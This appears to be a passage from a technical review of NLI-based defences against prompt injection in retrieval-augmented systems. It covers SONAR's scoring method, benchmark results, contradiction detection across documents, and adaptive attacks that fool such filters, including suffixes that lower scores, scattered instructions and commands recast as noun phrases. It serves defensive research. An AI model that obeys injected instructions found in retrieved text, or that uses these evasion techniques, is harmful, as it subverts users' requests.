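### Removing sentences that conflict with the user's request

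Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, use an NLI model to clean retrieved text before the main language model receives it. Their system, SONAR, splits the text into sentences *S*₁ to *S*ₙ and compares each with the user's trusted instruction *I*. It computes two numbers for each sentence:

*a*ᵢ = p(entailment | *I*, *S*ᵢ) − p(contradiction | *I*, *S*ᵢ)

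*c*ᵢ = p(contradiction | *S*ᵢ, *I*)

The first measures how compatible the sentence is with the instruction. The second reverses the order of the two texts and measures how strongly the sentence opposes the instruction. SONAR expresses each number as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average for that text, and combines them into a suspicion score:

*q*ᵢ = Z(*c*ᵢ) + Z(−*a*ᵢ)

A sentence becomes a "seed" for removal if its *q* is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average *q*. The table shows the calculation for an invented e-mail that a user wants summarised.

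| Sentence | *a* | *c* | *q* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a new meeting time | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.45 | Kept |
| Mentions the agenda | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.45 | Kept |
| Tells the assistant to disregard its task | −0.90 | 0.90 | 3.58 | Seed |
| Sets a different task | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.77 | Removed as a neighbour |
| Thanks the reader | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.45 | Kept |

The threshold for *q* is 2.98 here, so only the third sentence is a seed. SONAR then extends the removal to adjacent sentences whose *a* is at least half a standard deviation below average (−0.46 or lower here). The fourth sentence qualifies, but the fifth doesn't. Next, SONAR compares neighbouring sentences with each other and removes those strongly linked to a seed by entailment, up to two steps away. This can catch filler that belongs to the attack but doesn't itself oppose the user's request.

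SONAR also tests each sentence against hypotheses such as "This sentence is an instruction or command", and any sentence that scores 0.5 or more becomes a seed. If no sentence qualifies by either rule, SONAR uses the one with the highest *q* as a seed, so it normally removes something even from a harmless text.

The statistical test can't identify a seed in a very short text. The largest of *n* numbers can lie at most √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above their average. For three sentences, that limit is 1.41, below the required 1.5. Texts in AlpacaFarm, one of the main test collections, averaged 2.2 sentences before an attack and 3.2 after the simplest one. In many of these texts, the command test or the forced removal must have chosen the seed. Datta and colleagues found that changing the detection thresholds had no effect on the AlpacaFarm results and concluded that the NLI scores separate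 attacks very clearly. The shortness of the texts may also help explain why the thresholds had no effect.

### Attack success, task performance and speed

Datta and colleagues compared SONAR with nine other defences. The table shows four of them, with averages calculated from the published results. PromptLocate finds and removes injected text, DataFilter uses a language model to clean the input, SecAlign trains the main model to resist injections, and the last rewords the input. A higher task score means the model did more of what the user asked.

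| Defence | Attack success, AlpacaFarm | Task score, AlpacaFarm | Attack success, BIPIA | Task score, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 40.4% |
| SONAR | 0.4% | 87.2% | 4.8% | 61.3% |
| PromptLocate | 4.6% | 86.1% | 31.9% | 54.2% |
| DataFilter | 6.8% | 63.2% | 23.1% | 55.5% |
| SecAlign | 22.4% | 71.5% | 43.0% | 53.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 34.7% | 47.3% | 23.5% | 65.5% |

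The AlpacaFarm figures cover four types of attack on Llama 3 8B, and all four were meant to make the model print the same word. BIPIA is a better test because its injected tasks vary and can appear anywhere in the text. SONAR had the lowest attack success rate on all four BIPIA tasks, but it still let through 15% of attacks on code, which is hard to divide into sentences.

On a third collection, Open-Prompt-Injection, PromptLocate did slightly better than SONAR, with an average attack success rate of 2.4% against 3.9%. Datta and colleagues attribute PromptLocate's good results there to its training on that collection's data.

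Removing the neighbours was essential. When SONAR deleted only the seeds, attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the full system.

On clean AlpacaFarm texts, SONAR lowered the task score by about four percentage points on average across five models. This may understate the loss of information, because the score measured whether the model attempted the user's task, not whether its answer was factually correct. A summary could still score well if it lacked a fact that SONAR had deleted.

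SONAR averaged 42 milliseconds on clean texts, compared with 136 for PromptArmor, which uses a language model as a detector, and about 580 for DataFilter. On the slowest type of attack, SONAR took 325 milliseconds, almost as long as PromptArmor did. SONAR needs more computation for texts with more sentences, although a graphics card can process many sentences at once. The times for these short texts therefore don't show how long it would take on a 50-page report.

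### What a contradiction score measures

SONAR's results suggest that NLI models often score pairs of texts as contradictions when an ordinary reader would probably call them unrelated, such as "Summarise this e-mail" and a command to print a word. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) observed similar behaviour in bart-large-mnli, one of the three NLI models that Datta and colleagues tried. It gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to unrelated text.

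This tendency may help SONAR, because an injected command is usually out of place. But it is a serious problem for a filter that looks for factual disagreements, since harmless text on another subject would get the same score. Giri and colleagues therefore used only the entailment score when checking a generated answer against retrieved documents. To detect false documents, they added checks for contradictions within and between documents, and for signs such as suspicious phrases and unusual formatting.

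The system caught all 15 documents with an injected instruction and 8 of 15 with an appended contradiction. It caught 3 of 15 with subtle changes, such as false qualifiers, and none of the 15 with a swapped name or number. Some of the missed documents may never have reached the checker, because the count included false documents that the search failed to retrieve. But a swapped name or number leaves no inconsistency within a document, so an NLI model needs a correct document to compare it with.

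### Contradictions across retrieved documents

A system that retrieves several documents could use an NLI model to compare them in pairs. Twenty documents make 190 pairs. In April 2025, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested whether a general language model could instead check the whole set at once. They built 1,867 document sets, 62.5% of which contained one of three kinds of contradiction:

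- A self-contradiction lies within a single document.
- A pair contradiction lies between two documents.
- A conditional contradiction involves three documents, the third of which makes the other two incompatible.

In their example of the third kind, one document says that a family always spends its winter holidays in the tropics, and another says that the family skis every winter. Both can be true, but not together with a third document, which says that the family takes only one holiday a year, always in winter.

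The models had to say whether a set contained conflicting information. The table shows how often they detected two of the three kinds of conflict, when asked directly and when told to reason step by step.

| Model | Pair, direct | Pair, step by step | Self, direct | Self, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 83% | 21% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 64% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 49% | 33% | 3% |
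| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 39% | 1% | 23% |

Accuracy on conditional contradictions was generally between accuracy on the other two types. Step-by-step reasoning helped three of the four models but badly hurt Llama 3.3 70B, so the best prompt depended on the model. The larger models usually did better than the smaller ones with the same prompt.

The most accurate model, Claude 3 Sonnet, scored only 71.0% with step-by-step reasoning, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 62.5%. The models were usually right when they reported a contradiction, but even Claude 3 Sonnet missed 43% of the contradictions. With the direct question, its accuracy was 18.8 percentage points higher when the conflicting documents were far apart in the input than when they were close together. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

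The conditional contradictions may not be reliable test items. A language model generated them, and human annotators recognised a conflict in only 17 of the 40 they checked. In one published example, the first two documents are identical, so no third document could make them contradict each other.

These models are also old. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), on automated reviews of scientific papers, found that replacing a GPT model with Claude Sonnet 4 considerably improved detection of planted contradictions, especially when the conflicting statements were closely connected. Changing the review method improved detection further.

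In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a language model first answers the user's question from each document separately. An NLI model then compares every pair of answers and marks their source documents as conflicting if the contradiction probability is at least 0.5. The system keeps the largest set of documents without any marked conflict and prefers higher-ranked documents in a tie.

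Suppose four honest documents say that a bridge opened in 1932 and one false document says 1952. If the NLI model makes no mistakes, it detects that the false document contradicts the other four, so the largest compatible set contains only the honest ones. Unlike CoordGuard, this method can therefore catch a lone false document.

Shen and colleagues prove that their method almost always excludes false documents when the number of documents is large, provided that at most a fifth are false and the NLI model rarely errs. With eight honest documents, their condition requires the model to wrongly find contradictions between honest answers less than about 6% of the time. Their NLI model mislabels about 9% of ordinary pairs and 30% of pairs written to be difficult. These rates include every kind of labelling error, so they are only roughly comparable to the 6% limit, but that limit leaves little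 room for error.

### Corrections, neutral instructions and false premises

Legitimate and forged corrections both contradict the text they claim to correct, so an NLI model should give both a high contradiction score. A filter that keeps the largest compatible set could discard a legitimate correction, because copies of the old text may outnumber it. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes an attack that, like CorruptRAG, presents a false answer as the correction of a true one. A system needs information about the source and date to tell a legitimate correction from a forged one.

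Two statements can appear to contradict each other and still both be true. "The shop is open on Sundays" and "The shop was closed last Sunday" are compatible if last Sunday was a public holiday. A filter that deletes either one loses accurate information.

An injected instruction may also not contradict the user's request. In an example from Datta and colleagues, a retrieved text contains an instruction to give all replies in German, while the user wants a translation. The two are compatible, so both *a* and *c* are close to zero. SONAR relies on its command test in such cases, but that test may wrongly filter out recipes and maintenance manuals, which legitimately consist of commands.

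*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests injections that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. Without a defence, these injections succeeded in 11% to 23% of attempts on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests didn't include an NLI filter. For example, text that narrows a summary to one part of a report could pass such a filter because it still supports a request for a summary.

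An NLI model can't reject the question about Einstein's 1920 prize unless it also receives a passage with the correct year. For a three-way conflict like the impossible trip to Italy, a filter would have to combine two conditions into one premise and test it against the third. Twenty sentences contain 1,140 groups of three to test, and the NLI model would still have to add up the nights correctly.

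### Judgements that change with the order

If one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of contradictory sentences about mathematics and found that 49 of 495 judgements by language models were not symmetric. They also describe the total as 5 times 93, which would be 465, but the rate is about 10% either way. They cite earlier work in which human annotators were even less consistent.

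A filter that tests only one order may therefore accept a text it would reject in the other. Testing both orders doubles the number of calls, and the developer still has to decide what to do when the results differ. Rejecting a text if either order shows a contradiction catches more conflicts but raises more false alarms.

False alarms were already common in that study. Ten language models labelled 279 sentence pairs with 71% to 91% accuracy. Most recognised contradictions well but struggled with neutral pairs. Llama 3 labelled 35% of neutral pairs as contradictions, and Claude 3 labelled 9%.

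### NLI models and general language models as judges

An NLI model takes much less compute to run than a general language model. SONAR's main NLI model has 184 million parameters, while PromptArmor's detector has about 8 billion. With either model, the compute needed still rises quickly when a system compares every pair of texts. A semantic cache could avoid most of this computation by testing only its closest match.

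No experiment described here compares the two kinds of judge on the same reversed instructions, so their relative accuracy is uncertain. A general language model can read a whole set of documents and use background knowledge, which is an advantage with fragments, quantities and three-way conflicts. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* tested 13 language models as candidate NLI judges, using pairs that at least 80% of annotators had labeled the same way. It selected Gemma-4-31B-it, which did best. Pairs with such clear labels are easier than many that a filter would receive.

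A language model may also follow instructions in the text it judges. When Datta and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase inputs, the model carried out the injected task itself in 82.7% of cases. An NLI model only outputs probabilities for three labels, so it can't forward an e-mail or write a forbidden answer, but an attacker can still choose words that make it output the wrong label.

### Attackers who know the defence

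Datta and colleagues tested this by attaching machine-chosen text to each injected sentence to lower its contradiction score *c*. The attack succeeded at most 1.9% of the time because, they explain, the text didn't affect the other score, *a*, or the command test. The attack therefore targeted only part of the defence, and an attacker who knew all of it could try to fool every part at once.

Another attack scattered pieces of the injected instruction among sentences that agreed with the user's request. It succeeded less than 1% of the time, but SONAR's task score fell to 67–69%, compared with 82–89% under ordinary attacks. Datta and colleagues attribute the drop to the added sentences. An attacker who only wants to make the answer worse could still benefit.

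Similar models have failed against stronger attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers used a detector's confidence scores to improve their prompts. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors, at least two of which were classifiers built on BERT, a model family closely related to SONAR's NLI model. *PISmith* (2026), published two months before SONAR, found no existing defence that both withstood its adaptive attacks and preserved good performance on the user's task.

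An attacker may not need to optimise text by machine. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites an injected command as a noun phrase, without an imperative verb. The attack targets classifiers trained on text that sounds like an instruction, and SONAR's command test might have the same weakness.

According to *LongPIBench* (2026), defences that work on short inputs let more attacks through as the amount of harmless text grows. *MINE* (2026) tested several defences against an attacker who placed two injected passages on the document's own topic at opposite ends of the text. With one defence, which repeats the user's instruction after the retrieved text, attack success rose from 16% on short documents to 40% on long ones. This attack would also be a useful test for SONAR, which removes everything between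 its first and last seeds when it fills in a span. If it detected both passages, it could delete nearly the whole document.
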